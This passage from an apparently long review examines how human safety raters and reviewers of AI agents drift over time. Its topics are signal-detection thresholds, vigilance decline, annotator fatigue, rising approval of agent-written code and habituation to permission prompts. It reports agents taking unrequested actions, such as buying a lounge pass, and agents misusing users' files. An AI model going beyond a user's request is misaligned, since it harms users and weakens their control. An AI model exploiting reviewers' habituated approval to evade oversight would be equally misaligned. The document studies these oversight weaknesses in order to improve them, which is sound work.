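Suppose the fresh rater from the first section, who flags 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, labels 1,000 outputs from an old model and later 1,000 from a new one. Harmful outputs make up 20% of the first set and 2% of the second. The table holds d′ constant. For the new model, c either stays at 0, falls by 0.6 as in concept change, or rises by 0.6 as in the low-prevalence effect.

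| Model and threshold | c | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Reported harm rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 26.0% | 20% |
| New model, same threshold | 0 | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11.6% | 2% |
| New model, lower threshold | −0.6 | 19 of 20 | 243 of 980 | 26.2% | 2% |
| New model, higher threshold | 0.6 | 15 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 4.4% | 2% |

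The reported rate is wrong even when the rater's standard has not changed. The true rate fell by 90%, but the reported rate fell by only 55%, because most flags are false alarms once harmful outputs are rare. With concept change, the rater reports almost exactly the same harm rate for both models, so the figures show almost no improvement. With the higher threshold, the reported rate is closer to the true rate, but the rater misses five of the 20 harmful outputs instead of two.

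A fall of 0.6 in c is larger than expected from the realistic experiments without feedback. If c fell by only 0.13, as it did among the novices judging blood cells, the reported rate for the new model would be 14.1% instead of 11.6%. A rise of 0.6 is more plausible, because novices who had just judged blood cells with feedback went on to use a c of about 0.9.

A team might try to correct for the rater's errors. The reported rate depends on prevalence as follows:

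reported rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The formula works for a rater whose threshold has not moved. With the original hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 10%, a reported rate of 11.6% gives a prevalence of (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 2%. But if the threshold has moved, those rates no longer apply. After concept change, the formula gives about 20%, as if the model had not improved. After a shift to the higher threshold, it gives −7%, which is impossible, so the team can at least tell that something has changed.

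The example assumes that raters can recognize the remaining harmful outputs, and clear the harmless ones, as easily as before. Subtler failures would lower the hit rate, and blander harmless replies would lower the false alarm rate. Concept change requires ambiguous outputs to relabel, so it would add fewer false alarms if almost every harmless reply were plainly harmless.

If a retraining block lowered the rater's threshold again, bringing c from 0.6 back to 0, the rater would catch three more harmful outputs per 1,000 but wrongly flag 69 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a second person checks every flag, since missed outputs don't get a second look. But it would also make the raw harm rate less accurate, raising it from 4.4% to 11.6%.

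A rater can report a harm rate close to the true one and still get individual labels wrong. If c rose to 1, the rater would flag 23 of the new model's 1,000 outputs and report a harm rate of 2.3%, close to the true rate of 2%. But only 12 of those flags would be correct, and the rater would miss eight of the 20 harmful outputs.

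## Fatigue and loss of attention over sessions and campaigns

A rater's judgments can also change during a shift even when the share of harmful outputs stays the same. Someone who reads chatbot replies all afternoon may start to skim them, let doubtful cases through, or press the same button without thinking. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, mostly in people watching a display for rare signals. Studies of doctors reading mammograms and students labeling tweets are closer to safety rating, and fatigue explains less of their results than one might expect.

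### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, British radar operators kept missing German submarines, and in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why. He had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and report the rare double steps. In the results he published in 1948, detection fell steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out that this pattern describes group averages and that individuals often don't follow it.

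*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminders to concentrate are unlikely to help a safety team much.

Researchers still disagree about whether people mainly lose sensitivity over time or raise their criterion. John Swets reviewed the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s and found that people almost always raised their criterion as time passed. Sensitivity usually held steady, and where it fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

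Thomson and colleagues suspected that many such drops came from very low false alarm rates, the problem that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. They had people watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the team analyzed only responses to the targets and these lures, the criterion rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate agree that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact, but they think ruling out a real loss in every task is unwarranted.

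Lapses are a third possibility. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, so hits and false alarms both drop, and the formulas show lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. In one large study, an apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared when researchers reanalyzed the data with a method that allowed for lapses. A safety rater who skips the end of every fifth reply could appear to have lost skill while still judging the other replies as well as before.

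### Explanations for the decline

According to the resource-depletion account, difficult monitoring uses up a limited mental capacity, which is consistent with harder tasks often producing steeper declines in performance. According to the boredom and mind-wandering accounts, the cause is monotony. People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and some experiments found better performance when the task was more varied. In one experiment, performance declined in the easy and hard versions of a task but not in the medium one, although later work has not always replicated this result.

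Newer accounts assume that attentional capacity stays constant. In the resource-control account, people gradually lose control of their attention, which drifts to their own thoughts. In the opportunity-cost account, they weigh the task, often unconsciously, against other things they could be doing. An older explanation is that people at first expect too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare the targets are. This change resembles the low-prevalence effect, and rest would not necessarily reverse it.

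Hemmerich and colleagues, like Klein and Feltmate, doubt that one explanation covers every case. The explanations suggest different remedies for a safety team to try. Shorter sessions should help a depleted rater, while a bored rater may need more varied material.

### A million mammograms

Mammograms, like chatbot replies, stay on the screen until the person judging them has finished, whereas Mackworth's double steps lasted only a moment. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the decisions of 360 specialists in England who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The specialists worked at their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

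Readers screening women for cancer recalled 4.66% of them for further tests at the start of a session, and 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers they found did not change significantly, so most of the drop in recalls was in false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern as a rising criterion for recall combined with a shorter search.

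The specialists may still have missed slightly more cancers late in a session. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women, so some uncertainty remains even in a study this large. The estimated odds of detection fell by 0.2% for every five women whose images the specialists read, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In a similar Norwegian study of 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

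If safety raters behave in the same way, they will lean towards "safe" as a session goes on. The same shift improved the English specialists' overall accuracy because they began by recalling many healthy women for further tests. A rater who starts with few false alarms has less to gain from becoming more reluctant to flag outputs. The specialists also read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal, so their attention may have held up better than that of someone labeling chatbot replies for an hourly wage.

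### What rest restores

Breaks partly reversed the specialists' shift. Their recall rate was about 5% after at least eight hours without reading and 4.7% after all breaks of 20 minutes or more, but in both cases it fell again over the session. Rest mainly made them more willing to flag doubtful cases, which also brought back false alarms. A safety team that adds breaks may therefore see its reported harm rate rise with no change in the model.

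Laboratory experiments suggest that the benefit of a break can be short-lived. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* reviews evidence that performance declines clearly within 10 to 20 minutes of continuous work. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but the gain disappeared by the end of the session. The study cites earlier work in which longer breaks were more restorative but were followed by a steeper decline. What people do during the break may matter less. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which pictures of nature were not significantly more restorative than the comparison conditions.

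Rest can't undo changes in a rater's judgment that fatigue did not cause. For example, a rater who has come to interpret "harassment" more narrowly than colleagues do will probably still do so after a weekend off.

### Signs of tiredness in labels

Teams often have no agreed answers to check labels against, so they look for indirect signs of tiredness. These include faster responses, long runs of the same label, scores in the middle of the scale and falling agreement between raters. Each of these signs can also have causes other than tiredness.

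Speed is especially hard to interpret because practice also makes people faster. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per item fell quickly and then leveled off. Tired people can also slow down. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), people describing images produced 0.25 units of meaning per second in the fourth ten-minute round, down from 0.40.

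A long run of one label may mean that a rater is on autopilot, pressing a button without considering the item. But runs also depend on how often the rater uses each label. If the items come in random order, the average run length is roughly

1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

A rater who flags 10% of outputs gives about 5.6 identical labels in a row on average, and a rater who flags 2% gives about 25. Runs therefore get longer when a model becomes safer, even if the rater reads every word.

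Scores in the middle of the scale may come from a tired rater avoiding a decision or from an attentive one who is unsure. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) instructed raters of model outputs not to cluster their scores around the middle and advised them to take breaks. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence that tiredness pushes scores toward the middle.

### Falling agreement over seven batches

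*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracked several of these signs over a whole labeling project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practiced on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks.

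The team measured agreement with a version of κ (kappa), which corrects for the matches that random labeling would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of available labels. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch, at 0.82, and the fifth, at 0.64. The overall κ for the project was 0.76, which alone would not have shown the decline.

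Average runs of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of autopilot, but the runs are short. In the final dataset, 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels in those proportions would average runs of about 1.6 by chance. A student who carefully labeled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. A change in the mix of labels could therefore explain the longer runs, but the team did not report label shares for each batch.

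The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But speed did not predict agreement. They worked equally fast on tweets they agreed and disagreed about. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off.

Timing was a much better predictor. κ was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, 0.80 for the 506 they labeled between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labeled more than a day apart.

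### Whether fatigue explains the fall

The labeling was probably too light to exhaust anyone. At nine seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes, and the students spread the last batch over a month. If time on task had caused agreement to fall, these long gaps should have restored it, but the last batch had the lowest κ.

The academic calendar is a better explanation. The students labeled the first three batches during two weeks of normal lectures in March. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines in April, and the seventh continued into the end of the semester. Two students finished on May 24, the day before a university-wide pause in non-academic activities. They may have been tired from studying or less willing to think hard about tweets, and we can't tell which from the calendar. Because the study covers only one semester, the match between deadlines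 and agreement could also be a coincidence.

The importance of timing is also uncertain, because the students labeled the early batches close together and the late ones far apart, so anything else that changed between March and May could have produced the same link. If people's standards drifted apart steadily with time, tweets labeled several hours apart should show less agreement than those labeled several minutes apart, but both groups had a κ of 0.80.

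The students may also have talked to each other. A κ of 0.98 is very high for sentiment labels, and three people rarely label the same 901 tweets within a minute of one another unless they are working side by side. Abdulmumin and colleagues say that the students worked independently, and the software hid their labels from one another, but it could not stop them from talking. If they did compare answers early on, their agreement was artificially high at the start, which explains part of the later fall. Leaving out those 901 tweets lowers the average κ from 0.76 to about 0.68.

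Another possibility is that each student gradually settled on a different boundary between "negative" and "neutral". Disagreements over these two labels were more than three times as common as any other kind. Harder tweets are a less likely cause, since neither length nor the software's confidence that a tweet was in Setswana made much difference to agreement. But the team did not measure irony, which it names as one reason the boundary is hard to draw.

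Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. If the students had been conferring, this rule could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Random errors and a lean towards "safe"

You can't tell from agreement whether inattentive raters make random errors or lean in one direction. Suppose the fresh rater with 90% hits and 10% false alarms stops reading one output in five, and either guesses on those or presses "safe" each time. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. The last column shows how often two such raters would agree if their attention lapsed independently.

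| State of the rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Outputs called harmful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 180 | 82% |
| Guesses on a fifth | 82% | 18% | 1.83 | 0 | 244 | 70% |
| Presses "safe" on a fifth | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | 0.41 | 144 | 83% |

Guessing makes the model look worse, because most outputs are harmless and half of the guesses about them are false alarms. Pressing "safe" makes the model look better and hides more harmful outputs, yet agreement rises slightly. The version of κ in the Setswana study would rise from 0.64 to 0.65. Another common version, which accounts for how often raters use each label, would fall from 0.39 to 0.30.

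Defaulting to the middle of a severity scale also shifts the average rating. Suppose 10% of outputs deserve a 5 and the rest a 1, so the correct average is 1.4. A rater who gives every fifth output a 3 without reading it, and scores the others correctly, will average about 1.7. The average for the severe outputs will drop from 5 to 4.6. The ratings then overstate how harmful the model is overall while understating the severity of its worst outputs.

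### The order of hate-speech labels

An experiment on hate speech gives some evidence that annotators lean towards milder labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 Americans online to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets. Two randomly assigned groups went through their tweets twice, one labeling hate speech first and then offensive language, and the other doing the reverse.

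People labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness first and 54.4% when they judged it second, a statistically significant difference. They labeled 33.5% as hate speech in the first pass and 31.8% in the second, but this gap may be due to chance, since each person supplied dozens of the labels.

Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain why models performed worse when tested on offensive-language labels collected in the second pass. But annotators had already read every tweet once, so habituation could also have made the tweets seem less offensive. Annotators who had already labeled a tweet as hate speech may also have felt less need to label it offensive.

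The design of the form mattered more than the order of the two passes. A third group answered both questions on one screen and gave the fewest harmful labels, at 51.6% for offensive language and 26.8% for hate speech. This group also had the fewest screens to complete, so fatigue is unlikely to explain its milder labels.

In two other groups, people answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. The share of tweets they labeled offensive was almost the same whether the question about offensive language came first (58.5%) or second (58.8%). An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, also had inconsistent results. People found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, but the share they labeled offensive rose slightly, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second.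 General tiredness should not affect the two labels so differently.

### Long sessions with language-model outputs

There is little direct evidence on how ratings of language-model outputs change during a session. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated annotator fatigue but found no estimates of its size in the literature it reviewed, so it assumed values such as a 2% loss of performance at each workload threshold. Sessions can last long enough for a vigilance decrement. In *F-Actor* (2026), 12 researchers took an average of 56 minutes to rate 60 dialogues, most of them generated by a speech model.

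*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did check for fatigue, and it used longer outputs. Seven people compared 60 pairs of stories on six qualities, at a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, or about five hours of work. The team plotted each person's time per pair in order and kept the ratings of the fastest, a professional reader, partly because that person's pace stayed steady. A steady pace is weak evidence of steady judgment, since the Setswana students' agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off. The fastest median time was 108 seconds for two stories of about 450 words each, which would mean reading roughly 500 words a minute with no time left for rating.

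Raters may tire after fewer items when the outputs are long. For *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven graduate students to read the reasoning models write before answering harmful requests and predict whether the final answers would be safe. The team limited the test to 60 examples because of the workload, but the students still found it mentally taxing. Students given 100 examples with the correct answers to study first did worse than those who weren't. Chan and colleagues suggest that the examples taught them to rely on misleading cues, such as the length of the reasoning. Fatigue from the extra reading could also have contributed, as one student estimated that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. With only seven students and no measure of how their accuracy changed over time, the experiment can't separate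 the two explanations.

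## Rising approval among people who review AI agents' work

People who review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing code or managing email, decide whether to let that work take effect. A programmer may read an agent's code before adding it to a shared project, and a user may have to give permission before an agent deletes a file. In one large study, reviewers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, but the data can't show whether they had grown careless or the agents had earned their trust.

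### How approving differs from rating

A rater can label an output "harmful" or "harmless" with one click, but a reviewer who rejects an agent's work has to explain what is wrong, wait for a new version and check it again. Approval lets everyone carry on. People adjust their threshold for approval to account for the extra work and delay, so a busy reviewer may lean towards approval from the first day, before repetition has had any effect.

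Most of what agents ask to do is also harmless. If 97 of 100 commands are safe, someone who approves everything without reading is right 97% of the time. The search experiments suggest that when targets are this rare, people need more evidence before they object. Reviewers also seldom learn of their mistakes. A different programmer may find and repair a fault in approved code months later, so the reviewer remembers a long run of approvals that all seemed to go well.

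Reviewers can reasonably check a reliable agent less closely. The same reasoning doesn't apply to severity scores, because a threat is just as serious when it comes from a model that rarely makes threats. Rising approval is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than falling severity scores would be.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had written for public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They analyzed 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, dividing the sequence first into halves and then into tenths.

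| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | First and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | First and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
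| Median time from proposal to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The two approval figures reflect the same rise. The gap between the first and last tenths is larger than the gap between the two halves because the tenths are further apart in time. If approval rose steadily by 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last, the halves would differ by about 8 points, close to the 6.7 points that the team found.

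Reviewers could approve the work, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that they rejected the other 70%. About 61% of reviews in the first tenth gave no verdict, compared with 52% in the last. This drop accounts for about 9 of the 14.5 points by which approval rose, and fewer requests for changes account for the rest.

Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. The average rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001), but the change for any one reviewer is unreliable. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so one extra approval in either half of them moves that half's rate by about 12 points. For someone with 17 reviews and an average approval rate, chance alone would produce shifts with a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the 25 observed across reviewers, so many of the people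 whose approval fell may not have become any stricter.

### The comparison with human-written code

If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they should also have approved more code written by people. Yu and colleagues therefore collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written changes from the same projects. The reviews came from 1,851 people, 728 of whom had also reviewed agents' code.

In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human ones. Approval of agents' changes rose to 41.7% by July, while approval of human changes fell to 29.1% by June. Approval of human changes fell further in July, to 22.2%, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews. A general increase in leniency can't easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

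The comparison doesn't separate trust from habituation, because people can develop either toward a single source. It also uses monthly totals, because only 26 reviewers of agents' code had enough data to compare the same person across the two periods. Human-written changes may also have become harder to approve. If programmers began to hand simple jobs to agents, the work they kept would have been more difficult on average.

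### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code is usually good (earned trust), felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely after many changes that caused no trouble (habituation). The team favors habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments became rarer as approvals rose. Comments fell by 0.48 per review among reviewers whose approval rate went up by more than 10 points, but hardly changed among those whose approval rate was stable.

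That argument is weaker than it looks, because people have less reason to comment on code they approve. If approving reviews contained no inline comments and the number in other reviews stayed constant, the growing share of approvals would cut the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, almost the whole of the observed fall to 0.79. Approving reviews probably contain some comments, so the growing share of approvals would explain less of the fall than this. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so fewer comments can't show that they read less carefully.

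The evidence that workload caused the rise is also weak. The waiting time more than tripled, but it runs from the agent's proposal to the arrival of the review, so it includes hours when nobody was reading. The team had no measure of reading time. Longer waits were not reliably associated with more approvals (a correlation of 0.08, p = 0.21). A general backlog should also have raised approval of human-written code, unless reviewers rushed only the agents' changes.

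Three further checks narrow the possibilities without settling the matter:

- The typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so reviewers were not approving more because the changes had become shorter. Size says little about quality, though.
- In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But for any one person the two increase together, and most people had too few reviews to separate them well.
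- Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for Codex, Copilot and Devin alike. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewers changed. All of these agents received updates during 2025, however, so they could have improved together.

Interpreting the rise in approval also requires knowing how good the code was. When 40% of changes are sound, a hypothetical reviewer who approves 60% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones has an overall approval rate of 30%. The table shows two ways that rate could rise to 37%.

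| Situation | Sound changes | Approval of sound changes | Approval of faulty changes | Overall approval | Faulty changes approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60 |
| Better code, same reviewer | 54% | 60% | 10% | 37% | 46 |
| Same code, laxer reviewer | 40% | 60% | 22% | 37% | 132 |

The approval rate is the same in both cases, but in one fewer faulty changes get through, and in the other the number more than doubles. Yu and colleagues could not tell the two apart because they had no record of which approved changes later turned out to be faulty. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

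A break in reviewing might also help to distinguish the explanations. After several weeks away, a habituated reviewer should be stricter for a while, but a reviewer whose trust is well founded should not. The study's agents are also much older than today's, so even a firm answer would not show how reviewers respond to current ones.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents can run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate alone is little evidence of habitual approval, since most commands are safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything out of habit, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

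Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition within the session can explain only a small part of this, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and they may have brought the habit of approving from their normal work. The decline is also less certain than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who saw it late may have been people who clicked through prompts faster. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts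 with an automatic check.

We also cannot tell whether the testers lost sensitivity (d′) or raised their criterion for refusing, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and only the criterion rose.

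One remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deleting things and spending money.

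| Group | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model referred some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules let the most unrequested actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Selection explains part of that high rate, because anyone firmly opposed to a kind of action could choose "never" and not be prompted about it. But the gap remains in the last column, which counts every unrequested action, including those blocked by a "never" rule. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically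 reliable.

Fatigue does not easily explain this result. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, so cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. Writing a rule may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. The study took about 11 minutes, and Yan did not track whether approval rose during that time.

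Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake either. In the group that decided everything, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said they wanted. Before the task, people in the rule-writing group said the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of the 56 that came up as prompts.

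### What developers say about approval fatigue

Developers themselves describe trust, workload and habituation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

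Some of the other answers are more consistent with earned trust: 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Others suggest that workload was a factor. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some code planned to test whether it worked without reading it, and 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One person had instead grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

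Practitioners also said that they save their attention for riskier requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, rising approval of routine requests may do little harm. But the respondents were volunteers, and people may not notice how little they read. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the swapped command even though it was clearly dangerous.

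Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. A system that learns from past decisions and treats a tired user's approvals as real preferences would keep approving similar requests after the user had rested.

Many developers eventually stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a study that Anthropic released in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which would be a change of method more than a loss of interest.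 However, the study compared different people, and those who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys agent products and research and reports that the most common way to reduce permission prompts is an "always allow" button. Each click permanently adds to what the agent may do without asking. An analyst who counted only the remaining prompts would miss these decisions. The approval rate could even fall as the user became more permissive, because routine requests would no longer appear.

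The developer Simon Willison wrote in response to Anthropic's results that "Confirmation fatigue is real". Inattention is only part of the problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action, for instance because it showed a command but not which files it would change. Even an attentive user could have approved those actions. These reports can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail, because few people write about reviews that work.

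### Security warnings

Researchers have studied security warnings, such as the message a browser shows before it opens an unsafe page, longer than any other parallel to permission prompts. Both interrupt people who are trying to do something else. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings. Someone who has already read a message needs less time to recognize it, so the drop doesn't show that people had stopped caring about the danger.

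Brain imaging can detect a weaker response even when behavior looks the same. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 young adults 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. They also mixed in another 20 screenshots that appeared only once, to check whether tiredness could explain a falling response. Activity in visual areas and several other regions declined steadily across all six showings, but it rose in two regions of a network linked with mind wandering.

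In Kirwan's study, warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screenshots in some brain regions, including one associated with anticipating unpleasant events. But the responses to both weakened at about the same rate in those regions, so the warnings' greater importance did not prevent habituation. An earlier imaging study, summarized in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), found faster habituation to warnings than to ordinary software. Kirwan's participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so their brain responses can't show how they would have acted on a real warning.

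Habituation to harmless messages can also spread to important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment showed that people who get used to ordinary notifications respond less to security warnings that resemble them. Changing how the warnings looked or how people had to respond to them reduced the effect. If an agent uses the same box to request harmless file searches and permanent deletions, reviewers could therefore pay less attention to the deletions, even if deletions are rare.

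Polymorphic warnings, which change appearance each time they are shown, seem to slow habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that people habituated substantially less to these warnings than to conventional ones, as measured by brain scans and mouse movements. The experiments did not show whether the benefit would last once the novelty wore off.

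Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tested this over longer periods by scanning people's brains and tracking their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and partly recovered by the next day, but not enough to stop a decline over the week, according to the team's summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). Varied warnings held attention better, and four versions were enough. The text-message study of moral judgment also pointed to incomplete recovery overnight.

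Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week field experiment that measured how often people heeded warnings about the permissions that apps request. This rate dropped substantially with the standard version, but with the varied version it fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. This is the best evidence that changing a warning's appearance affects decisions as well as attention.

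In 2019, Busse and colleagues repeated an experiment on habituation to security warnings and did not reproduce the original data, according to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026). They had added a payment for participants and made some smaller changes, which may explain the difference.

It is also uncertain how much varied prompts would help people who review agents. Adherence is a good measure when every warning deserves attention, but most permission prompts concern safe actions. A user who found each new design slightly alarming might refuse more safe commands as well as more dangerous ones. That user would have a lower criterion for refusing but would be no better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Varying the design also doesn't help when a prompt leaves out what the command will do.

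## Measuring whether the rater or the model has changed

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether AI agents' code had improved or its reviewers had become less strict. Safety teams have the same problem when they rate each new version of a model later than the one before, because by then the raters have seen more harmful outputs. Suppose the mean severity of a chatbot's outputs falls from 3.2 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. The fall can come from two places:

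fall in mean severity = improvement in the model + increase in the raters' leniency
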